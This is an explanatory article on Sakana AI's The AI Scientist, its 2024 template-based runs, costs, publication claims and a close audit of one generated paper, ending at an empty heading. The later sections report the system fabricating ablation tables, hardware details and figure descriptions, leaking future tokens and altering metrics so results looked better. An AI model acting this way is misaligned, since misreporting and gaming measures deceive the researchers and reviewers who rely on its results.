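# Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, from the 2024 preprint to the 2026 Nature paper

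## The AI Scientist and how machine learning papers are judged

The AI Scientist is a program that uses large language models to carry out research in machine learning, the study of programs that learn tasks from data. It proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for the experiments, plots the results, then writes a paper and reviews it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, developed it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The project produced two systems with the same name, one in 2024 and one in 2025, and *Nature* published a paper on both in March 2026.

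*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) has eight authors, four of whom share first authorship. According to the paper, Chris Lu conceived the original idea and built the first working system, and Cong Lu had the idea of using an existing coding assistant to do the programming. Robert Tjarko Lange wrote core parts of the Automated Reviewer, the language-model program that scores papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. Yutaro Yamada wrote the core of the second system. David Ha of Sakana AI and Jeff Clune of UBC guided the project. Six of the eight authors are employees of Sakana AI or consultants to it (Clune takes no payment from the company), so much of the evidence about the system's quality comes from people with a stake in it.

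The developers chose machine learning because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer. A program can write such an experiment, run it and read the result without a laboratory, and a small one finishes within minutes. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) expected the approach to extend to biology or physics wherever a machine can execute the experiments, but the system in the *Nature* paper still does only computational work. Machine learning also supplies the system's own parts. In UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), co-author Shengran Hu describes, as a direction for later work, a system that would use its discoveries to become better at making discoveries.

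### Earlier automation of science

Programs that do part of a scientist's work are much older than language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) begins its history with DENDRAL, a 1960s program that worked out which chemical structures could have produced a given mass spectrum, a chart of the masses of a substance's fragments. The Automated Mathematician of the mid-1970s used rules of thumb to model mathematical discovery, and reportedly found the prime numbers and several conjectures. Unlike these programs, Adam, a robot built by Sparkes and colleagues, did laboratory experiments. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to pick out enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, proposed candidate genes, and tested them by growing yeast strains that lacked those genes. It formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its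 experiments confirmed 12 of them. The team verified three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They judged one of Adam's conclusions wrong, because the model left out a form of regulation that could also explain how the yeast grew. Clune, in the UBC Science article, calls The AI Scientist the first AI shown to go through the entire research process on its own, but whether that is right depends on what counts as the process. Adam had already gone from hypothesis to experiment and back, though only for one kind of question about one organism. The 2024 system was new in covering every step, including choosing the idea, searching the literature and writing the paper.

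### Timeline and the two systems

Sakana AI counts a year and a half of work up to the *Nature* publication. The main dates, with the successor added, are:

- August 2024: Lu and colleagues post a preprint, a paper that authors put online without waiting for peer review, on the first system.
- February 2025: Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, report an independent test of that system, carried out at the University of Siegen and the National University of Singapore.
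- April 2025: Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) present the second system, The AI Scientist-v2, and report that one of its papers scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop.
- 8 July 2025: *Nature* receives the manuscript that covers both systems.
- 11 February 2026: *Nature* accepts it.
- 25 March 2026: *Nature* publishes it online.
- October 2026: Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, present a successor. All five authors work at Sakana AI.

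The *Nature* paper describes two systems, which it calls template-based and template-free. The template-based system, from 2024, edits a code template that people give it. The template is a small working experiment with plotting code and the skeleton of a paper. The template-free system, from 2025, writes its own experiment code and searches through many variants of it. The workshop paper came from the template-free system, so the paper's success is not evidence about the template-based one.

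Much stronger language models have come out since the ones used to produce these results. The 2024 preprint used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B. The template-free system in *Nature* relies mainly on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-4o and o4-mini in smaller roles. The *Nature* paper was published in March 2026, after seven months between submission and acceptance, and its newest models are from around the middle of 2025.

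### Language models and agents

A large language model works on tokens, pieces of text roughly the size of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which Lu and colleagues write in the preprint as $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$. The symbol $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A computer draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The result may be English prose, a Python program or the typesetting code of a scientific paper. This procedure does not guarantee that a statement is true, and a model can produce a number or a citation that has no source, which researchers call a hallucination.

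An agent is a program that puts a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes code, and the program runs it and adds the output or error message to the model's input. This lets an agent repair code that crashes, but it helps much less when code computes the wrong thing without producing an error message.

### What a machine learning experiment contains

For their test, Beel and colleagues prepared a small experiment that predicts how people will rate films. It uses MovieLens-100k, a public collection of 100,000 ratings, split 80/10/10. In such a split, the program learns from the 80 per cent, the training data. Researchers use the next 10 per cent, the validation data, to choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model. They keep the last 10 per cent, the test data, for the final measurement. A program that has already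 seen the test ratings can score well by memorising them, so any overlap between training and test data makes a result look better than it is.

The measure in this case was the root mean squared error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat r_i - r_i)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is a rating that somebody gave, $\hat r_i$ is the predicted rating and $n$ is the number of ratings. Lower is better.

An error of 0.94 means little without a baseline, the unmodified method run on the same data. Suppose the baseline has an error of 0.95, and a new method that changes both the learning rate and the way the program represents films has an error of 0.94. The comparison doesn't show which change helped. Researchers can test this with an ablation, which means removing one component and running the experiment again. If the error stays at 0.94 with the old representation of films, the new representation contributed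 nothing, and a paper that attributes the improvement to it is wrong even though the error it reports is correct.

Luck can also make a method look better than it is. Training starts from random values and usually goes through the data in random order, both set by a number called the random seed. For example, three seeds might give the baseline errors of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, and the new method 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97. The averages are 0.95 and 0.94, but the new method's results have a standard deviation of 0.03, three times the supposed gain. Someone who ran each method only once could have got 0.96 and 0.91 and reported a 5 per cent improvement. To guard against this, Yamada and colleagues made the 2025 version repeat selected experiments with different seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

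### Peer review, conferences and workshops

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish mainly in journals. Two of the leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The organisers send each submission to several researchers in the field, who score it and list its strengths and weaknesses. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Reviewers work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the code, so they can miss mistakes that can't be detected from the text.

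A conference has a main programme and a number of workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with lighter review. Lu and colleagues submitted The AI Scientist's work to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects ideas that did not work. In the *Nature* paper, they report that the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main ICLR conference in 2025.

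NeurIPS reviewers give each paper an overall score from 1 to 10 and separately rate its soundness, presentation and contribution, as well as their own confidence. A 6 means "weak accept", and Lu and colleagues put the average accepted paper at about 6. The Automated Reviewer follows the NeurIPS guidelines, so its scores can be compared with that figure, but a score also depends on the venue. The successful workshop manuscript averaged 6.33 from human reviewers, yet The AI Scientist's developers judged it below the standard of the main ICLR conference.

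Human review is also noisy. Among 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, the preprint reports a correlation of only 0.14 between the scores that two reviewers gave the same paper (1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 that they are unrelated). In 2021, NeurIPS measured the noise directly by sending roughly a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. One committee's decision correctly predicted the other's 73 per cent of the time, but most papers are rejected, which makes agreement easier. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore only modest evidence of a paper's quality.

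### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best, while reliability is how often its output is sound. Suppose a system writes 100 papers a year, and 40 of them contain a serious error in both its first and second years. Its best paper would get into a workshop in the first year and a main conference in the second. The system has become more capable but not more reliable, and someone who sees only the best paper from each year cannot tell whether its reliability has changed.

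Some evidence suggests that AI agents have developed unevenly in this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding information on the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The Princeton team treats reliability as separate from the average success rate and divides it into several components: whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its performance, and how much harm its failures do. They measure the first component, consistency, by averaging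 $(2p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0 if it solves it in half its runs, and only 0.36 if it solves it in four runs out of five.

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, the more open-ended of the two benchmarks. They ran each benchmark with a single agent design, and neither resembles writing a research paper, so their figures can't be applied to The AI Scientist. The results are still evidence against the assumption that a stronger model will also be reliable.

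How much this matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. The AI Scientist's developers did some of the checking themselves before peer review, filtering the template-free system's outputs by hand at each stage and then choosing three manuscripts for the workshop. They did not edit the text. The acceptance of one of the three is evidence of capability, but an estimate of reliability would also have to count the papers the developers set aside.

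## The 2024 version: research that starts from a code template

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist starts from a code template, written by people, that trains a small model within minutes. The template includes a paper skeleton in LaTeX, the typesetting language used for most machine learning papers. People also supply one or two simple example ideas, such as changing the learning rate, and the program comes up with about fifty more.

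The system's instructions limit the language model to ideas that are feasible with the code provided, and they rule out further datasets. People therefore choose the data and the baseline method in advance, although the system can add measurements and plots. Sakana AI's announcement described the system more broadly, as free to explore any possible research direction once it has a template.

### The three templates

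Lu and colleagues prepared three templates by adapting open-source code. One concerns diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Many image generators work this way, but the models in this template produce points on a flat surface. The points should form one of four patterns, among them a pair of half-moons and a dinosaur. Besides the training loss, the template reports an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

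$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the real points and $q$ that of the generated ones. It is zero if the two distributions match, so lower is better. Researchers have studied diffusion in two dimensions much less than image generation, and Lu and colleagues hoped that this left room for useful discoveries.

The language template, NanoGPT, trains a small transformer to predict text one character at a time. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models. The training data are the works of Shakespeare and two collections of Wikipedia text. The code runs three random seeds on Shakespeare but only one on each Wikipedia collection, so a small improvement on the Wikipedia text could easily be luck. Many researchers have already optimised this task, so Lu and colleagues expected significant gains to be hard to find.

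The remaining template is for studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then improves dramatically on them. The template trains a small transformer on four sets of problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2). It repeats the training with three random seeds and counts the steps until the network solves every validation problem. Researchers understand grokking poorly, so a study can be useful if it identifies what speeds up or delays the effect, even if it doesn't improve on a benchmark.

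### Ideas and the novelty check

To get an idea, the program sends the language model the template's code, a description of the topic and an archive of all the ideas so far, and asks for another. The prompt describes the model as an ambitious doctoral student who wants to publish a significant paper. The model replies with a title, an outline of the changes to the code and the results to collect, and scores from 1 to 10 for how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is. It has up to three rounds to revise the idea, which the program then adds to the archive. Lu and colleagues took this method from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly varies earlier solutions and keeps a diverse collection of them. In The AI Scientist, the language model produces the variations.

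One run on grokking started from a human's example idea, which was to increase the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment) during training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then proposed varying the size of the network, comparing two training algorithms under different learning-rate schedules, and favouring low numbers in the training data. These are sensible experiments that a student could have suggested. The model rated all three between 7 and 9 on every scale. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to overrate their own ideas.

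The model checks each idea's novelty by searching Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It writes a query, reads the abstracts of the top ten results, and either gives a verdict or searches again, for up to ten rounds. Its instructions are to be harshly critical, but also to call an idea novel if sufficient searching has turned up no paper that overlaps significantly with it. A model that searches with the wrong terms will find no overlapping paper and pass the idea. According to the prompt, queries work best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or its authors, which is little help in finding papers it can't recall. GPT-4o passed all 51 ideas in its grokking run, while Llama 3.1 405B passed only 31 of 51 in its diffusion run. Each model judged its own ideas, so these figures don't show which model's ideas were more original.

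In the full design, the archive also holds the review scores of finished papers, which would let the model build on what had worked. Lu and colleagues left these scores out of their experiments. They generated the ideas without waiting for reviews, so that many projects could run in parallel, and saw no drop in the average score. The 2024 results therefore do not test the repeated cycle of discovery that the researchers call open-ended, in which the system learns from its earlier papers.

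### Experiments with Aider

The system leaves the programming to Aider, an open-source coding assistant by Paul Gauthier that connects a language model to the files of a software project. The model names a file, quotes the lines to change and writes their replacements, and Aider makes the edit. For each idea, Aider receives the experimental plan and the template's baseline results, and lists up to five experiments. It changes the code for one of them, and the system runs `experiment.py` with a fixed command and returns the results. Aider then takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, revises its plan and moves on to the next experiment.

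If the code crashes or runs for more than two hours, the program sends the error back to Aider, which has up to four attempts to get an experiment to work. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, but Aider found and fixed the problem in every run that produced a paper. After the experiments, Aider rewrites the plotting script and describes each figure for use in the paper, although it works only with text and can't see the figures.

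With only five experiments, a project that tries a new component at five different strengths has none left for an ablation. The repair loop also doesn't catch code that runs without errors but tests something other than the idea.

Results for Aider show how large that gap can be. According to Aider (2024), the assistant attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the smaller version of a benchmark that tests whether programs can resolve real problem reports from software projects. A solution counted as plausible if the edits applied cleanly, contained no syntax errors and broke none of the project's existing tests. Aider had up to six tries at each task, alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and reached a plausible solution for all 300. Only 79 (26.3 per cent) passed the hidden tests that check whether the problem is gone. That was the best result at the time, ahead of rival agents with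 11.7 to 20.3 per cent. A new research idea has no such hidden tests, so The AI Scientist had no equivalent way to find the plausible solutions that were wrong.

The developer had also designed Aider for use by a person who approves or corrects each change, and called it "probably unwise or at least highly inefficient" to let an AI agent work on a code base unsupervised. The AI Scientist used Aider without that supervision. Lu and colleagues reported that Aider solved 18.9 per cent of the full SWE-bench, and wrote that this level of reliability, together with their own additions, made it possible for the first time to fully automate machine learning research. The figure is not a direct measure of how often The AI Scientist would succeed, because its templates are a few small files, whereas a SWE-bench task involves finding the right place in a large project.

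Coding agents have improved greatly since then. In August 2024, the month of the preprint, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's ranking on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), with 97.0 per cent on 1 September 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, no longer runs new models on the benchmark because scores have so little room left to rise. Vals AI gave the models only a command line, without the map of the code and the editing tools that Aider supplies, so most of the progress since 2024 probably comes from the models themselves.

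However, the 97 per cent overstates what the models can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 tasks, ones that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests require a function with a particular name that the task description never mentions. A model that had only the description should fail most of these tasks and score around 84 per cent. Higher scores suggest that models saw some of the solutions during training, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes. Even 84 per cent would be far better than Aider's result in 2024, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

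### Writing the paper

Aider uses the journal and the figures to fill in the LaTeX skeleton section by section, from the introduction to the conclusion, and revises each section once. To reduce hallucinations, the prompt limits Aider to actual experimental results and real citations.

The related work section is written last. The model has 20 rounds to search Semantic Scholar for papers to discuss or cite, and it writes a note on where and how to use each paper it selects. The program copies the paper's bibliographic entry into the file, which ensures that the cited paper exists, but the sentence citing it can still misdescribe it. Aider then goes through the whole draft again to remove repetition.

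A LaTeX file with certain errors will not compile, so the program passes the error messages to Aider for up to five rounds of corrections. If the file still does not compile, the project ends without a paper, even if its experiments worked.

### What the runs produced

Lu and colleagues ran each template with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were available only through their makers' paid services, and DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. In the table, an idea passed its experiments if the code ran to the end, and a paper was complete if it compiled. The Automated Reviewer assigned the scores.

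| Template | Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments passed | Papers | Mean score | Highest score | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 | 250 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | 5 | 300 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 | 5 | 10 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 | 3 | 120 |
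| NanoGPT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 | 250 |
| NanoGPT | GPT-4o | 52 | 44 | 30 | 16 | 3.25 | 5 | 300 |
| NanoGPT | DeepSeek Coder | 52 | 37 | 23 | 23 | 3.21 | 4 | 10 |
| NanoGPT | Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 41 | 21 | 21 | 2.31 | 3 | 120 |
| Grokking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 | 250 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | 2.92 | 3 | 300 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 46 | 38 | 36 | 3.13 | 4 | 10 |
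| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 36 | 30 | 30 | 2.00 | 3 | 120 |

Adding up the three templates gives the following totals. The 154 ideas include the four examples that people supplied.

| Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments passed | Papers | Papers per 100 ideas | Cost (US dollars) | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 54 | 750 | 9.04 |
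| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 29 | 900 | 20.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 58 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 47 | 360 | 5.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 54 per cent of its ideas into papers and GPT-4o only 29 per cent, but much of this difference comes from GPT-4o's trouble with LaTeX. GPT-4o finished the experiments for 69 ideas, compared with Sonnet's 83, but failed to complete the write-up for 24 of them. Sonnet completed the write-up for all 83. On the language template, GPT-4o finished the experiments for more ideas than Sonnet, 30 against 20, but produced fewer papers.

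DeepSeek Coder had the highest yield at a tiny fraction of the cost, even though it often failed to use Aider's tools correctly. However, many of its papers and many of Llama's lacked sections or results. A high yield in these tables means that the system reliably produced a document, but not that the research was sound.

The automated reviewer gave Sonnet's papers the highest average scores on all three templates, from 3.44 to 4.05. On the NeurIPS scale, 3 means "reject" and 4 means "borderline reject". The reviewer ran on GPT-4o, so a bias toward its own model's writing can't explain Sonnet's lead. Lu and colleagues also found Sonnet's papers the best when they read them.

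Lu and colleagues selected ten papers to present in detail, most of which apply a known technique in a new place. A diffusion paper, which scored 4, varies the amount of noise across the surface using a coarse 5 × 5 grid and a finer 20 × 20 one. A paper on grokking compares ways to set a network's initial random values, and finds that two of them lead to grokking much sooner than the usual defaults. Another speeds up grokking by creating extra training examples, swapping or negating the numbers in a problem. Both scored 5. A language modelling paper adjusts the learning rate with Q-learning, a method that learns from rewards which action to take. Lu and colleagues considered this creative but poorly suited to conditions that change during training, and the paper scored 3.

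### The cost of 15 dollars a paper

Sakana AI announced a cost of approximately 15 dollars per paper, and the preprint's abstract gives a figure of less than 15. Lu and colleagues divided the total cost by the number of papers, so the figure includes spending on ideas that produced no paper. Most of the money went on fees for the language models that did the coding and writing. By this measure, Sonnet's papers cost from 6.60 dollars each (diffusion) to 12.50 dollars (language modelling). GPT-4o's papers cost about 20 dollars on average, so the claim of less than 15 does not hold for every model in the experiment.

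The figure excludes the cost of hardware. A run of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, processors then used to train large AI models. Lu and colleagues call the computing cost negligible and note that their experiments used little of the processors' capacity and would probably have taken about as long on cheaper ones. But renting the same machines would cost 192 dollars per run, assuming 2 dollars for each of the 96 processor-hours. Fees were 250 dollars for a run with Sonnet and 10 dollars for one with DeepSeek Coder. Including the rental, a Sonnet paper would cost about 16 dollars instead of 9, and a DeepSeek paper almost 7 dollars instead of 33 cents.

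It also leaves out human work. Someone has to find suitable code, cut it down to an experiment that finishes within minutes, tune the baseline and write the plotting script. In the 2024 experiments, this work was spread over many papers, including 106 from the diffusion template alone. A researcher who wants a single paper on a new subject has to do all of it for that one paper. Lu and colleagues also advise people to inspect the code by hand before trusting the results. An hour of a researcher's time would cost more than the fees for most of these papers.

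### The claim of conference-level papers

Lu and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that The AI Scientist can produce papers that exceed the acceptance threshold of a top machine learning conference, as judged by the automated reviewer. Sakana AI was more exact in its announcement, which said that the reviewer had rated papers as "Weak Accept". That is a score of 6, the threshold Lu and colleagues had set, so the best result met the threshold but did not exceed it. Lu and colleagues also write that a few of Sonnet's papers passed. These must all come from Sonnet's diffusion run, because no paper in the other 11 runs scored above 5. None of the ten papers they chose to present scored above 5.

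The 38 papers in the successful run averaged 3.82, so at most 21 of them can have scored 6, even if all the others received a 1, the lowest possible score. Twenty-one is 7 per cent of the 290 papers from all the runs, and the true share is probably much lower. The same reviewer, with the same threshold, accepted 31 per cent of a sample of human-written papers that ICLR, a top conference, had rejected in 2022. By the developers' own measure, then, The AI Scientist's papers did considerably worse than those rejected papers.

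The highest of 290 scores probably also overstates the paper's quality, because the top score tends to go to a paper that was lucky with its review. Human reviewers could have judged whether the paper deserved its 6, but Lu and colleagues did not submit the 2024 papers to a conference. In the *Nature* paper, they concede that The AI Scientist cannot yet meet the standards of top-tier publications, or consistently meet even those of workshops.

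## A 2024 paper examined, and the failures its developers reported

Lu and colleagues scored the 2024 papers automatically, and they also read one closely and compared it with its code and logs. That paper, the 11-page *DualScale Diffusion*, came from "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the sixth idea in a run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the diffusion template. They call the paper representative, although its score of 5 was above the run's average of 3.82.

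### The idea and the code

A diffusion model removes noise with a network called a denoiser, which receives a noisy point and the current step number and predicts the noise in the point. In the template, the denoiser is a single small network. Sonnet proposed replacing it with two parallel networks, a global branch to capture the overall shape of the pattern and a local branch to capture the fine detail. A third, smaller network would learn how much weight to give each branch at each step. Sonnet rated the proposal 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues, some of whose earlier papers are on diffusion, found the idea well motivated and knew of little work on it.

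In slightly simplified notation, the new denoiser predicts the noise as

$$w_1(t)\,G(x,t)+w_2(t)\,L(Wx+b,\,t),$$

where $x$ is the noisy point, $t$ is the step, and $G$ and $L$ are the global and local branches. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive and add up to 1. The matrix $W$ has four rows and two columns, so $Wx+b$ turns the point's two coordinates into four numbers. This "upscaling" is the only difference in design between the branches, and it is supposed to help the local branch with fine detail.

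The code computes the four numbers but passes only the first two to the local branch. Both branches therefore receive two coordinates. The only difference is that the local branch's pair has gone through an extra linear transformation, which can stretch, rotate or shift the pattern. The program ran without an error message, so Aider had no reported error to repair.

Readers who have only the paper cannot discover this mistake, because the text and the equations both describe a four-dimensional input. Lu and colleagues praise the paper's precise mathematical description of the algorithm, but that description is wrong about the input. It also gives the weighting network two layers, while the final code has three.

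### What the results support

The table shows the estimated KL divergence for each version of the denoiser on the template's four patterns. Lower is better.

| Version | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Half-moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, fixed equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
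| "Weight analysis" | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Final version, deeper weighting network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

Lu and colleagues checked the main results against the experiment logs and found that they matched exactly, including the rounding to three decimal places. On the dinosaur dataset, the final version reduced the divergence by 12.8 per cent, from 0.989 to 0.862. They also thought the generated points looked better, with fewer strays. They were impressed that the system had refined the weighting network after weaker early results and had made a new plot of how the weights change from step to step.

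*DualScale Diffusion* claims more than these numbers support. The table shows that every new version did worse than the baseline on the half-moons. The final version went from 0.090 to 0.093, an increase that the paper lists as a "3.3% improvement", and the conclusion claims reductions on all four datasets.

The table also undermines the claim that the learned weights are the key innovation. Fixed equal weights gave the best result on the dinosaur, 17 per cent below the baseline. Learned weights did better than fixed ones on the other three patterns, so they may help, but the 12.8 per cent gain is not evidence that they do.

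Even that gain could be due to chance. The paper describes the "weight analysis" run as a study of how the learned weights behave, and mentions no change to the network. If the system trained the same network again, the result on the dinosaur moved from 0.871 to 1.034 by chance, a difference of 0.163, which is larger than the reported gain of 0.127. The paper gives only one result for each version and pattern, so a reader cannot tell how much the results vary with the random seed.

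The comparison with the baseline is not quite fair either. Two branches make the denoiser about twice as large, and average training time rose from 37 to 75 seconds. The paper reports the longer training time but calls the comparison fair because all versions used the same training settings. A single network of twice the size would have been a better baseline.

### Invented details and visible flaws

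According to the paper, the experiments ran on an Nvidia V100 processor with version 1.9 of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The system had no information about the hardware, which was an H100, and guessed the PyTorch version without checking, though a reader would have no reason to doubt either claim in the paper.

The paper's description of the generated dinosaurs is a more serious case. The description is that the later versions have "sharper contours and better-defined features", although the 2024 version of The AI Scientist could not see its own figures. Lu and colleagues did look at the figures and also saw an improvement, so the description may be true, but the system had no observation to base it on.

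The paper has other obvious flaws. It refers to its experiments by labels from the log, such as "Run 2", and skips from Run 3 to Run 5 without explanation. In two places a sentence breaks off after "12.8", probably because a percent sign in LaTeX hides the rest of the line unless the writer marks it as text. The bibliography has only nine entries, and two are for the same work.

### Why the method may have worked

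*DualScale Diffusion* attributes its results to the balance between global structure and local detail. Lu and colleagues doubted this explanation because nothing in the design except the faulty upscaling layer directs one branch to the overall shape and the other to the detail. In its announcement, Sakana AI called the paper's interpretation "slightly unconvincing".

They thought the system had built something close to a mixture of experts, a design common in large language models in which a gate decides how much each of several networks contributes to the output. On this account, the two branches start out almost alike, and training makes them specialise in different stages of denoising. The learned weights did change from step to step, which fits this explanation. Lu and colleagues accept that the branches could have come to divide the work into global and local features, but say the claim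 needs more rigorous investigation.

An ablation that gave both branches the original coordinates could have separated the two explanations. If the gain had remained, that would have shown that the upscaling contributed nothing. The system did not run this ablation, but it did run an experiment with fixed weights. On the dinosaur dataset, the version without a gate did best, which fits neither explanation well. The larger network or chance could account for that result.

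### The automated review

The Automated Reviewer gave the paper an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection. Some of its criticisms were valid, including the increased computation, the lack of ablations and the simplicity of the datasets, though The AI Scientist could not choose the datasets.

The review does not mention the worse result on the half-moons or the false claim of reductions on all datasets, though the reviewer could have found both in the text. It lists the "comprehensive empirical evaluation" as a strength. It also criticizes the paper for not clearly explaining its "autoencoder aggregator", a component the paper does not have. The phrase may have come from the reviewer's prompt, which included an example review of another paper.

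Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer identified only some of the paper's shortcomings. They credit it with asking for more detail on the upscaling, but none of the four questions in the review they print mentions upscaling. The reviewer reasonably recommended rejection but missed the paper's worst errors.

### Failures that only the code or the logs reveal

The preprint also lists failures from the other papers. The hardest to catch are ideas that the system implemented wrongly, as with the upscaling layer. StyleFusion, a language modelling paper that scored 5, has a similar problem. It adds a component to the network that adjusts how each character is processed according to a style, which the network learns from labels. The paper doesn't explain where the labels come from. Lu and colleagues examined the work and found that the code appeared to assign them at random at every training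 step. A careful reader could notice the missing explanation, but would need the code to find out how the labels were assigned.

Some language modelling ideas effectively cheated by leaking information from future tokens. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. The measure is only valid if the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If a change to the code gives the network some information about the token it is supposed to predict, perplexity falls although the model has become no better at predicting text. A reader might be suspicious of a large gain on such a heavily studied task, but a small leak produces a small and believable gain. Only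 the code can settle the matter.

The system also sometimes changed how a measure was calculated, then compared the new values with the baseline's old ones. For example, if a new method divides the training loss by two, its loss will be half the baseline's even if their predictions are equally good. A reader can detect this from the paper if it defines both measures, and otherwise needs the code.

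In rare cases the system invented entire results. An early version of the writing prompt required it always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, and when it had not run the ablations, it sometimes made up a whole table of them. Lu and colleagues therefore instructed it to use only actual results. An invented table makes the work look more careful than it was and can be impossible to recognise from the paper alone. Anyone checking the logs can spot it at once, because they contain no such experiment. The system still frequently invented facts about matters such as hardware.

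Lu and colleagues suggest that later work add a program that looks for faults in the code, or one that tries to reproduce the results independently. Reproduction would expose an invented table, but it would not have exposed the upscaling error, because the same code would contain the same mistake.

Readers also can't tell from a finished paper how many other ideas failed or how repetitive the ideas were. Different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ones. Lu and colleagues chose four diffusion papers to present, two of which split the denoiser into a pair of networks.

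### Failures that a reader can detect

Readers can spot an error in comparing two numbers whenever the paper prints both, as with 0.090 and 0.093. Lu and colleagues describe such errors as a known weakness of language models. Such errors could do more harm during the experiments, where a model that mistakes a worse result for a better one may plan its next experiment around the wrong version. The finished paper might not show the mistake.

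The system ran at most five experiments per idea, so it could rarely check whether a method would still beat a baseline with the same number of parameters, amount of computation or running time. Lu and colleagues suspect that StyleFusion worked partly because its extra component made the network larger. A reader can spot a possibly unfair comparison like this if the paper describes the network well enough, but needs another experiment to test whether it was unfair.

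Missing sections, unreadable plots, tables wider than the page and broken references to figures are easy to spot, but it takes a reader who knows the field to notice that a paper has overlooked the most relevant earlier work. Two of the ten selected papers, both on grokking, have no related work section, and one of them still scored 5. Lu and colleagues suggest running the writing step several times, which might add the missing sections but would not improve the experiments.

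### Runs that got out of hand

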